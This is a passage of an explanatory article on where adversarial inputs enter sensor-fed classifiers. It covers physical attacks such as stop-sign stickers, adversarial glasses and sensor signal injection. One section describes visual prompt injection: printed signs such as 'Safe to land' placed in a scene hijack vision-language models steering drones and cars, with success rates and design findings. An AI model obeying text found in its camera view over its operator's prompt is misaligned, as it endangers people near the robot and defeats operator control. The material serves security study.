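# Where Adversarial Inputs Enter Machine-Learning Systems Fed by Sensors

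## The parts of a sensor-fed classifier and the points where an attacker can act

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "dog" or "car", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Engineers usually build an image classifier by fitting a mathematical function, usually a neural network, to many labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. The fitted function then labels new inputs. It can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately made or altered so that a learned model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the term to about 2014, though researchers had fooled simple spam filters with altered emails ten years earlier.

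Many classifiers in use get their input from a sensor. The sensor measures a physical situation, software turns the measurement into an input, and a link delivers that input to the classifier, which labels it. Researchers who study adversarial examples often start instead from an image file and look for the smallest change that flips its label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, pointed out that all earlier work had assumed an attacker who could feed data straight into the classifier. The gap between this research and sensor-fed systems has narrowed since, but *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still describes research on fooling models and research on failures of whole physical systems as two largely separate lines of work.

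### From a road sign to a change of speed

Consider a car that adjusts its speed to the posted limit. A camera behind the windscreen photographs the road, and a speed-limit sign is in view. Software crops the photograph around the sign and resizes the crop to the small fixed format that the classifier takes. A link carries the crop to the classifier, which outputs a label such as "limit 50", and a controller sets the speed. In symbols:

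- **m = s(w, z).** The scene *w* is the physical situation that the camera is there to measure: the sign, the light on it, the road behind. The signal *z* is anything an attacker sends to the sensor itself, such as a beam aimed at the lens. On an ordinary drive there is no such signal. The function *s* stands for the camera, and the measurement *m* is the digital photograph that comes out of it.
- **x = b(m).** The function *b* is the cropping and resizing software. Its output *x* is the built input.
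- **x′ = c(x).** The function *c* is the link. If it works properly and nobody interferes, it changes nothing, and *x′* equals *x*.
- **y = f(x′).** The classifier *f* turns the delivered input into a label *y*.
- **a = d(y).** The controller *d* turns the label into an action *a*, here a speed.

Composing these steps gives the label *f(c(b(s(w, z))))*. An attacker who puts a sticker on the sign changes *w*, and the effect reaches the classifier only after the camera has blurred it and the software has cropped and shrunk it. An attacker who controls the link chooses *x′* directly. The later an attacker enters the chain, the more exactly he can set what the classifier receives. Entering earlier usually requires fewer privileges, since objects such as road signs are in public places.

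Real vehicles are more complicated than the example, which has one camera, one frame and one label. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, describes self-driving cars that merge data from several sensors, follow objects from one frame to the next and predict their motion before planning anything. The example is enough to locate an attack, but not to tell whether the attack would cause a crash.

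### Components, connectors and trust boundaries

Software architects describe a system as components, which store, produce or process data, and connectors, which carry data between them. The camera, the cropping software, the classifier and the controller are components, and the link *c* is a connector. This vocabulary suits security analysis because it applies to a system that is still being designed. *Towards logical specification of adversarial examples in machine learning* uses component-based models for that reason, to find the threat of adversarial examples at that stage.

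The division is a modelling choice, and it can be unclear. *Components and connectors*, a set of University of Washington course notes, discusses a connector that packs data into a format for transmission and unpacks it at the other end, and asks whether it is still only a connector if it does richer computation on the way. The same question applies to a link that compresses images, because compression discards detail and makes *x′* differ from *x* even with no attacker present. An analyst can treat the compression as part of *b* or *c*, but must do so consistently.

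The car also has more than one connector. The symbol *c* marks the last link before the classifier, but another link carries data from the camera to the cropping software. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, includes one attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. An attacker at that point alters *m*, and the cropping software processes the altered photograph as if it were genuine. This is still a connector attack, with one more processing step between the attacker and the classifier.

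A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram marking where data should be checked before it is trusted. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the lines between the public internet and a private network, between separate operating-system processes, and between user and kernel memory. Calls across such a line often need authentication, and the receiving side may need to validate the data. In the car, the link between the cropping software and the classifier can meet these requirements if the sender attaches a cryptographic code to each image and the receiver rejects any image whose code does not match.

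All of Microsoft's examples lie inside computers and networks. A camera's lens is also a trust boundary, but it is much harder to secure because light from a road sign carries no signature and the camera accepts whatever light arrives. A cryptographic code that the camera attaches to its photograph proves that the photograph came from the camera, but proves nothing about the sign.

### Four entry points

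The chain from scene to classifier has four entry points, which are places where an attacker can change what the classifier receives.

| Entry point | Symbol | What the attacker changes | In the speed-limit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | *w* | The objects or surfaces in front of the sensor | Stickers on the sign |
| Sensor | *z* | The sensor's reading of an unaltered scene, by means of a physical signal | A light aimed at the lens |
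| Input-building software | *b* | The code or settings that turn a measurement into an input | A shifted crop that cuts off a digit |
| Connector | *c* | Data on its way to a component | A swapped image on the link to the classifier |

The boundary between scene and sensor is the easiest to miss. Attacks on either one are physical and don't involve breaking into a computer, so catalogues tend to group them. *Physical Countermeasures*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, covers patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts as well as laser pointers and light bulbs. The entry does distinguish their purposes, with patterns used to disrupt the model and lights used to disrupt or degrade the sensor. The difference matters in practice because a road crew can find a sticker and peel it off, whereas a beam leaves the sign unchanged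 and anyone who inspects the road afterwards finds nothing wrong with it.

Official terminology is coarser still. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses one capability, "testing data control", for an attacker who perturbs the inputs of a deployed model. All four rows of the table fall under it. That is reasonable for a taxonomy that also has to cover spam filters and credit scoring, but it doesn't help a designer decide which part of the car to protect. Attacks on the training data or the model's weights are a different threat, because they change *f* itself.

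### The pipeline view of 2016

The idea of locating attacks along a chain goes back to *SoK* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), who set out to model "the entire data pipeline, of which ML is a component". Earlier threat models had treated learning algorithms in isolation. In their pipeline, a system using a trained model works in four stages: it collects input features from sensors or data stores, processes them digitally, runs the model on them, and passes the output to another system or a person to act on. One of their examples is a car that recognises a stop sign in a video image and stops. They wrote that adversaries can manipulate the collection or processing of data, corrupt the model, or tamper with its outputs.

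The table above splits that pipeline's collection stage into scene and sensor, and its processing stage into software and connector. It omits tampering with outputs because an attacker who overwrites the label *y* doesn't need an adversarial example.

Papernot and colleagues also drew a distinction that much later work relies on, between attackers with direct access, who set the numbers that enter the model, and attackers who work "through pipeline only", whose changes must survive every stage before the model. They concluded from the few physical experiments then available that changes made through the pipeline need adapting to it and often have to be larger.

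### The people around the system

The diagram so far leaves out people, who can have several roles in a system. An operator runs the system or acts on its output. A sensed person is someone whom the sensor measures, willingly or not. An attacker causes a wrong label, and a victim suffers the resulting harm. One person can have different roles in different systems, or two roles at once in the same system.

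One person can hold different roles in different situations. The driver of the car is its operator, and she is also the likely victim if someone tampers with the sign. She becomes a sensed person when a camera at her office door checks her face. If she wears spectacle frames printed with a pattern that makes the face recogniser mistake her for a colleague, as in one experiment that Papernot and colleagues describe, she is the attacker. If a stranger holds a photograph of her face up to the same camera, a known trick that Kurakin and colleagues mention, she is a victim even if she is not in the building. "Attacker" is a technical term here and implies no moral judgement, so it also covers a demonstrator who wears a patterned shirt to escape automatic surveillance.

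People's roles in the system affect what an attack has to achieve. At CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, a neural network helps staff align crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The network labels successive stretches of a radiation signal while the crystal turns, and human operators pick the alignment region from the resulting curve (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*). A single flickering wrong label would look implausible to the operators, so errors have to persist smoothly over many neighbouring stretches to mislead them. The car's driver has less chance to check, because she never sees the cropped image and the car may act on the label before she has noticed the sign.

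The CERN case is unusual because it has no attacker. The perturbations that Fink and colleagues construct represent background radiation and electronic noise, and the "adversary" is a search program that looks for the worst noise consistent with the physics. The same mathematics applies to deliberate attacks, but the conclusions differ because an attacker can aim for the worst case, while noise reaches it only by chance.

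### Goal, knowledge and access

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can access. Serban and colleagues stress that this attacker is hypothetical, and that whether a real one exists depends on the application.

Attackers have different goals. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success, such as "no overtaking" for a "limit 50" sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "limit 120". The attacker may also want to put a system out of action. Papernot and colleagues give the example of false images that make a self-driving car stop and block a motorway. These differences make published success rates easy to misinterpret. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in machines that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or objectives.

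An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where he knows the model completely, through grey-box to black-box, where he knows little or nothing about its internals and may at most submit inputs and observe outputs. His access is the set of entry points he can reach. Knowledge and access can vary separately, so a single scale from weak to strong doesn't capture both. The 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue comes close to using such a scale when it describes "AI model access" as a range from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where its data originates. The engineer who trained the sign classifier would be at both ends of that range if she put stickers on a road sign, because she knows everything about *f* but can change only *w*. A mechanic who clips a device onto the link inside the car can rewrite *x′* without knowing anything about neural networks.

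Papernot and colleagues sorted published attacks by both properties, and by 2016 there were already examples of every combination:

- **Full knowledge, direct access.** This is the classic laboratory attack, which uses the model's own parameters to compute a small change to an image file.
- **Full knowledge, pipeline access only.** The printed spectacle frames belong here.
- **No inside knowledge, direct access.** Researchers submitted images to a commercial online classifier, trained a substitute model on its answers, and used the substitute to craft images that the original misclassified 84.24% of the time.
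- **No inside knowledge, pipeline access only.** Photographed printouts misled a phone app whose model differed from the one used to design them.

Later threat analyses, such as *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021), use separate lists for an attacker's access and knowledge.

An attacker's knowledge and access do not determine each other, but an attacker can sometimes use access to gain knowledge. The attackers in the third case used their access to obtain a substitute model, and someone who can take a device apart may recover the model stored on it. A careful threat model therefore includes both what the attacker knows at the start and what they could learn through their access.

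### The bounded-perturbation model

Most of the mathematics of adversarial examples rests on one simple threat model. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled input *x* and may replace it with any *x′* that is close enough to it:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The attacker's budget, ε (epsilon), is the maximum size of the change to the input, as measured by the norm ‖·‖ₚ. If *v* is the list of changes to the numbers in the input, then ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three versions are common. The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The L0 "norm" is the count of numbers that changed.

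The choice of measure affects which changes count as small. Suppose the crop of the road sign is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, giving 12,288 numbers between 0 and 255. Adding 8 to every number produces a faint haze over the whole image, with an L∞ size of only 8, an L2 size of about 887 and an L0 size of 12,288. Raising a single number by 200 produces a tiny bright speck, with an L∞ size of 200, an L2 size of 200 and an L0 size of 1. Kurakin and colleagues used L∞ and kept ε at 16 or below in their physical tests, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

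The inequality applies to *x* and *x′*, the original and altered inputs just before the classifier. It therefore describes an attacker at the connector, with *c(x) = x + v*, who can change each number separately and exactly. A researcher who reports robustness "at ε = 8" has assumed that the attacker acts there, usually without saying so.

The assumption is odd as a literal description of a car, because an attacker who can rewrite every pixel on an internal link has no reason to stop at ε and could send a clean picture of a different sign. The budget makes sense where a person or detector would notice a larger change, but nobody inspects images on that link. The model is easier to defend as a test of how sensitive *f* is to small changes, which Serban and colleagues give as a reason to study adversarial examples regardless of whether attackers would use them.

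For attackers who enter earlier, the bound is wrong in two ways. The first is that it allows inputs they could never produce. Fink and colleagues proved this for their CERN system, where software rescales each stretch of signal by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Readings of 1, 2 and 3, for example, become roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Raising the last rescaled value by 0.1 stays within a budget of 0.1, but the average is no longer zero. Because rescaling always gives an average of zero, no sensor signal could have produced the new list.

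Fink and colleagues ran a standard attack toolkit directly on the network's input for 296 test signals, without accounting for the rescaling. By the toolkit's count, only 9.5% of the signals withstood attack. When they checked each supposed adversarial example against the deployed software and the noise they considered physically plausible, the figure rose to 76.7%. This higher figure is optimistic because the search can miss attacks that exist.

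The bound also excludes inputs that an attacker acting earlier in the pipeline can easily produce. A black sticker on a white sign changes some pixel values by 200 or more, far more than any commonly used L∞ bound ε allows, yet the driver may mistake it for dirt.

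## Attackers who change the scene in front of a working sensor

An attacker who alters the scene changes only *w*, the objects in front of the camera, so his changes must still work after the camera photographs them normally and the software crops the image for the classifier.

### Printed images photographed by a phone

In 2016 it was unclear whether small adversarial changes to an image would still work after a camera captured it. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large public image collection. They used full knowledge of the network to compute adversarial versions of ordinary images, then printed the original and adversarial versions on an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a phone and used software to crop out each picture, taking no steps to make the changes more likely to survive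 this process.

They compared several ways of computing the change. Their "fast" method calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would make the classifier less accurate, then shifts every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Their "least-likely class" method takes many small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which gives a finer pattern.

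With ε at 16 and 102 randomly chosen images, the network labelled only 36.4% of the photographed fast images correctly. The attack did not cause all of these errors, because the network also mislabelled about 20% of the photographed clean images. The finer method worked better than the fast one on files but far worse on photographs, with the network labelling 1% of its images correctly as files and 60% as photographs.

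To measure this loss, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate, which is the share of images that fooled the network as files but that it labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. The rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 72.2% for the least-likely-class method, which makes finer changes. Choosing images that fooled the network with high confidence as files helped the fast method but made the least-likely-class method do worse after printing. Their explanation was that the finer methods reach high confidence through delicate adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing disturb. When they applied distortions by computer, changes of brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the attacks made with the finer methods.

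The setup was easy for the attacker, with a flat page, normal indoor light, and a camera pointed almost straight at the paper.

### Why distance, angle and light destroy a pattern

A small adversarial change works because thousands of slight adjustments push the network's output in the same direction. Each adjustment has to reach the network in roughly the right place and at roughly the right strength. When the camera is far away, each pixel averages several neighbouring spots of the attacker's pattern, so a light spot next to a dark one turns grey. Viewing the pattern from the side makes it look narrower. Sunlight and shade make its colours brighter or darker, and the camera adds noise.

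Printing distorts an adversarial pattern before the camera captures it. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) computed changes to whole faces that fooled face recognisers every time when supplied as digital files. Those changes altered a pixel by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that digital attacks usually alter the whole image, but someone who tampers with a road sign can't alter the trees and buildings behind it.

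Researchers disagreed in 2017 about how much realistic changes of view protect against these attacks. As *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, one group concluded from experiments that such changes made attacks hard to carry out, but two other groups soon demonstrated attacks that worked.

### Optimising over many views at once

One of those two groups was Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, stops looking for a pattern that works in one image and looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. The attacker searches for the pattern *q* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

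E[ log P(k | t(q)) − λ · d(t(q), t(q₀)) ], with t drawn at random from T.

- *q* is the pattern that the attacker will print or paint, and *q₀* is the object's ordinary appearance.
- *t* is one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle, a light level and some camera noise. *t(q)* is the image that the classifier would receive under those conditions, so *t* stands for the camera and the input-building software together.
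- *T* is the distribution from which the conditions come. The attacker chooses it, as a guess at what the real camera will meet.
- *E* is the average over *T*.
- *P(k | t(q))* is the probability that the classifier assigns to *k*, the wrong label that the attacker wants. The negative of its logarithm is the usual "loss", so making the logarithm large makes the expected loss small.
- *d* measures how different two images look. Athalye and colleagues used distances in a colour space where equal distances look about equally large to people. The weight *λ* sets how much the attacker gives up to stay inconspicuous.

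Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. An attacker who considers only the frontal view picks the first pattern. Over both views, the average log-probability is about −2.3 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the method picks the second. This suits an attacker whose object a car will photograph many times, because the logarithm heavily penalizes near-total failure in any one view.

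Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. They photographed it from many viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and gave the correct label in 2. For a baseball coloured to pass as an espresso, the classifier gave the intended label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. It labelled ordinary printed copies of both objects correctly every time.

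Making the pattern robust to a wider range of conditions in *T* generally requires a larger change to the object, so an attacker who wants the pattern to work from everywhere must make it more visible. The pattern may also fail under conditions outside *T*. Athalye and colleagues had to add the printer's colour errors to *T* because colours varied from one print to the next.

### Stickers on a stop sign

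Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs. They mixed simulated conditions with real photographs of signs, since a simulation can miss physical effects. They confined the pattern to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. They shaped the resulting black and white stickers to look like graffiti, on the theory that people expect vandalised signs and ignore them.

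They trained two research classifiers for these tests; a later section covers commercial sign readers. In stationary tests they photographed a stickered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The first classifier labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour while filming with a phone, and the classifier gave the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against the second classifier, similar stickers produced "speed limit 80" in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the sampled frames. Another design, with the words "love" and "hate" as graffiti, had a 66.67% success rate against the first classifier.

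Two details make these figures less alarming for a whole car than for a classifier alone. In four of the first classifier's 15 positions, the winning wrong label had a probability below 0.5, so a controller that required high confidence would have rejected it. The researchers also cropped the sign out of each photograph by hand, to match the images used to design the stickers. When they cropped somewhat at random instead, the label the attacker wanted appeared in 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other, though some wrong label still appeared in at least 90% of cases for both. The cropping software *b* therefore affects which wrong label appears more than whether one appears.

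A car also needs a detector, a program that finds the sign in the full photograph so it can be cropped out. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these stickers did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method had fooled one detector, YOLO. The exchange shows that a negative result can quickly become outdated when attackers have not yet targeted the component being tested.

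An attacker who changes the scene has to alter every object he wants misread, a practical drawback that no optimisation removes. *Adversarial camera stickers* avoids this by putting the sticker on the camera, and other attackers aim light into the lens, but both methods act on the sensor rather than the scene.

### Glasses that change who the wearer is

The attacker who wears patterned spectacle frames is also the person being sensed. Sharif and colleagues printed such patterns on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. The researchers optimised the pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer so that it would work in more than one, and favoured smooth patterns because cameras capture abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels poorly.

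Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two recognisers, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. They call an untargeted attack dodging and a targeted one impersonation. Dodging succeeded in at least 97% of photographs in five of six trials. In the other trial it succeeded in 80%, and only with larger frames. The wearer in that trial was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspected that the recogniser had learned to associate glasses with him.

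Impersonation was less reliable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of photographs, and two other pairings succeeded every time, but two more succeeded only about one time in six. Operators can make impersonation harder by refusing any match below a minimum probability, which cut the Jovovich figure to 48.48% and the two weakest pairings to zero. The tests took place in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance, and with neutral expressions.

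Later researchers made the disguises less conspicuous. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) produced glasses that were more robust and less noticeable. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes adversarial face masks and medical bandages. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a two-camera system identified participants in 47.57% of frames without makeup, 33.73% with randomly chosen natural-looking makeup and 1.22% with makeup designed to defeat the system. The random makeup is a useful control because it separates the effect of wearing makeup from the effect of the design.

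A road authority can in principle guard its signs, but a face-recognition system has to accept whatever face a person brings to it, even when that person is the attacker. The operator also may not be able to tell an attack from an accident. Sharif and colleagues note that a shopper who wears the frames to avoid tracking by merchants can plausibly blame the software for its mistake.

### How much freedom real attackers have

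The turtle, the stickers and the glasses all took skill to make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked why a real attacker would go to that trouble. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

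They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input:

| Class | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
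| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise passing guards and a face recogniser |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries a required content or function | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

Most published defences assumed the bounded-perturbation model, which comes closest to the first class. Gilmer and colleagues found no real product where that model described the threat. Pirates, for instance, crop the boxing match or film it off a television screen, and their viewers accept the result. Gilmer and colleagues also considered the glasses a poor fit, because an impostor at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which fools the guard as well as the software.

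Gilmer and colleagues added a test that many defences fail, the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will get an ordinary input wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attempts within its own ε limit, by altering only the background around each digit. The defended model classified none of the digits correctly, although they remained perfectly legible.

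Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in part. He argued that studying small perturbations is useful basic research that may later help with the more realistic threats. He also objected to judging security by the overall number of errors, because an error that an attacker can easily find and repeat at will is worse than a more common one that the attacker can't predict. The paper acknowledges that the bounded test also has a practical advantage. If a change is small enough, everyone can agree that the correct label stays the same, so a computer can score thousands of altered images without people labeling each one. Goodfellow and others had proposed this test as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but Gilmer and colleagues observed that this had not happened by 2018.

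In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) turned the criticism into a calculation for companies. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, that the robust model is no more accurate on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors do equal harm. The robust model is then the better choice only when *z* is smaller than *p* × *A*. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, robustness is worth a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, before counting any extra training cost. The answer changes if errors caused by attacks do far more harm than ordinary ones, which is likely for a car at a junction.

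Raff and colleagues also examined well-known cases from inside and outside the laboratory, including a printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition. They objected that a person could crop the sticker out of the image, and that such an odd hat would draw attention to someone trying to avoid it. In a fraud against a Chinese government tax system, criminals passed a face check and obtained $77 million using stolen photographs and deepfakes (computer-made imitations of real people), so they did not need a small perturbation. Raff and colleagues called for benchmark threat models that represent whole systems, but they defended laboratory attacks as a way to find out what models have learned and why.

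For the designer of a particular system, Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument. A speed controller that is safe only against changes below ε is still vulnerable to an attacker with a bag. But the fix belongs outside the classifier *f*, because improving *f* doesn't help when the sign has been knocked down and there is nothing to classify. A controller that uses a map showing a stop sign at the junction can handle both a missing sign and a stickered one.

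### Text in the scene as an instruction

Since these debates, engineers have begun to control robots with vision-language models, networks that take images and text as input and output text. An operator might give a drone a prompt such as "choose a rooftop that is safe to land on", and the model outputs a choice of rooftop from the camera image, with an explanation. Instead of *f(x′)*, the system computes *f(p, x′)*, where *p* is the operator's prompt. Instructions are supposed to arrive through *p*, but the camera image can also contain words, and the model may act on them.

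Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with printed and simulated signs. Their attacker can't touch the robot or see inside the model, but knows the task and the prompt and can try out signs on the same model beforehand. The attacker chooses the words and their appearance, including colour, size and position. As with expectation over transformation, the researchers looked for one sign that would work across several images, since the attacker can't know exactly which photograph the robot will take.

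They attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, in three tasks, and then tried the signs on images that had played no part in the design:

| Task | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

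Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The columns without a sign show that InternVL often gave the harmful answer anyway. For driving, the sign raised its rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to hijack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these rates don't measure how vulnerable current systems are.

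The researchers also tested a small robot car with a second vehicle blocking its way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the blocking vehicle and 93% with a sign beside that vehicle. In a simulated city, a drone always chose a clear rooftop over one covered in debris until the words "Safe to land" were added to the debris-covered roof. It then flew to that roof in 92% of runs.

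A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white hijacked GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases, while poorly chosen words with an optimised appearance did so in 6.3%. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.75%. Signs tailored to a single image had a success rate of 84% on that image but only 48% on new ones, much as the subtlest perturbations of 2016 stopped working when photographed.

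Text widens the set of harmful scenes. The stickers had to cover part of the stop sign because the classifier received only the sign. A vision-language model receives the whole view, so a poster on a wall or a board in someone's hands can affect it. The sign classifier could give only the labels on its list, while an attacker can use text to request any action the robot can take. The attacker's skill also matters less, because although the optimised signs worked best, anyone can write a sentence and try it. Whether a scene is harmful also depends on the prompt. The words "Safe to land" on a roof would not affect a car but could crash a drone. Some harmful scenes will involve no attacker, since shops already sell shirts printed with road signs.

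The bounded-perturbation model hardly applies to such a sign, because the camera photographs it accurately and the system reads it correctly. The system mistakenly treats a stranger's words as if they came from the operator. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the sign needs at most to look unsuspicious to passers-by. Burbano and colleagues found that Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish-English signs also worked, so people nearby may be unable to read the instruction.

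Removing all text from the image would stop these attacks but would also prevent robots from reading signs they need in public. Drivers obey handwritten detour signs and the boards that road workers hold up, and a car that ignored them would be dangerous. The car also can't require a password from every road worker. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation, which is hard. In one trial with their robot car, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe and told the car to go.

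## Attackers who make a sensor misreport an ordinary scene

An attacker can leave a sign alone and make the camera measure it incorrectly by choosing the signal *z* in *m = s(w, z)*. Researchers call this signal injection. If an attacker puts stickers on the sign instead, the camera works normally and the photograph shows the stickers.

Some attackers inject the kind of signal a sensor is built to measure, for example by shining a lamp into a camera. Others exploit out-of-band responses, which the sensor's designers didn't intend. A voice microphone may record ultrasound, for example, and a motion sensor may register sound as movement. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, survey only the unintended responses. Under their definition, an attack must make the digital reading differ from the true physical quantity.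 Holding a flame to a thermometer doesn't qualify, because the thermometer really is hot. Cryptographic codes can't stop these attacks, because the false signal enters before the sensor digitises its measurement.

### Intended and unintended responses

An earlier formal treatment by Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, concentrated on the techniques of attack. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, start instead from the weaknesses of the hardware. They divide a sensor into a transducer, which turns a physical stimulus into a voltage; circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the voltage; an interface that sends out the numbers; and a power supply. Each part can respond in three ways:

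- **Intended response, f(x).** The input *x* is of the right physical kind and within the designed range, such as speech at a microphone.
- **Out-of-range response, f′(x).** The input is of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound at a microphone. The dash only marks a different function, not a derivative.
- **Cross-field response, g(z).** The input *z* is of the wrong physical kind, such as laser light at a microphone. Its effect adds to the intended output or distorts it.

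To find cross-field responses, Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. They use a seven-by-seven matrix with one cell for each conversion from one kind of energy into another. A sensor is open to attack if a chain of conversions in the matrix can turn the attacker's signal into an electrical one. For example, when a laser injects sound into a microphone, the light produces heat, the heat moves the microphone's membrane, and the movement produces a voltage.

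A possible path is usable only if each conversion along it is efficient enough. Many circuits drift with temperature, but Xiao and colleagues found no attack that used heat directly, since heat is hard to send over a distance or change quickly. Radio waves rarely affect the mechanical parts of motion sensors, probably because those parts are only micrometres across and ordinary radio waves are far longer.

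The two surveys define the field differently. Xiao and colleagues count a blinding laser as out-of-range because of its strength, whereas Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude any visible light aimed at a camera. Counts of "out-of-band attacks" from different papers therefore aren't comparable, but someone protecting a car needs to consider both kinds of signal.

### Transducers that resonate or saturate

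Many phones and fitness trackers contain an accelerometer made of a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts, and the sensor converts the shift into a voltage. Sound also pushes on the mass. At most frequencies the push is too weak to matter, but at the frequency at which the mass naturally swings, small pushes build up into a large movement. This is resonance. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, modelled the result as a sum:

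ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁A₀ cos(2πFt + φ).

Here *s(t)* is the true acceleration at time *t*, and *ŝ(t)* is what the sensor measures. *A₀* is the strength of the sound, *F* its frequency and *φ* its timing within a cycle. *A₁* is the share of the sound's effect that gets through, and it is largest at resonance. To check the formula, the researchers shook an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a 2.9 kHz tone at it. The output was the sum of the two movements.

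A camera's transducer can saturate. Each light-sensitive element has a maximum output *c*, so *f′(x) = c* for any brightness *x* above the saturation limit. A strong enough beam drives pixels to their maximum. If a sign's digits lie in that area, the photograph shows only white there, and no software can restore the digits from it. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, point out that the input cannot be determined from a saturated reading.

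### Amplifiers that turn fast signals into slow ones

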